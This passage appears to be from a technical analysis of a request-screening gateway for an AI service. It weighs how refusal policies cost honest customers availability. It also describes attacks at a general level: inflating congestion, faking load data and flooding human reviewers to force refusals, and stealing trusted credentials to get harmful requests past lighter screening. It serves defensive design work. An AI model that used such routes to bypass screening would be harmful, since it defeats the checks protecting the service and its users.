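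Refusing requests gives an attacker a new way to reduce the service's *availability*. In ordinary traffic, the 34% policy refuses 3.4% of all requests. That rises to 6.7% if extra traffic doubles the share of congested slots, and to 34% if false load data makes every slot look congested. Neither attack gets more harmful requests through, but both leave more honest customers without an answer. Sending doubtful requests to human reviewers doesn't remove the problem. Besanson's system refuses when reviewers can't decide in time, so an attacker can cause refusals by flooding the reviewers with requests.

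The gateway can refuse fewer requests if the operator can verify who sent each one and trusts some customers not to send harmful ones. If these customers send at least 41% of requests during congestion, the gateway can screen theirs lightly, screen 18/19 of the others fully, and meet both limits without refusing anyone. But an attacker who steals a trusted customer's credentials could get 20 of 100 harmful requests through.
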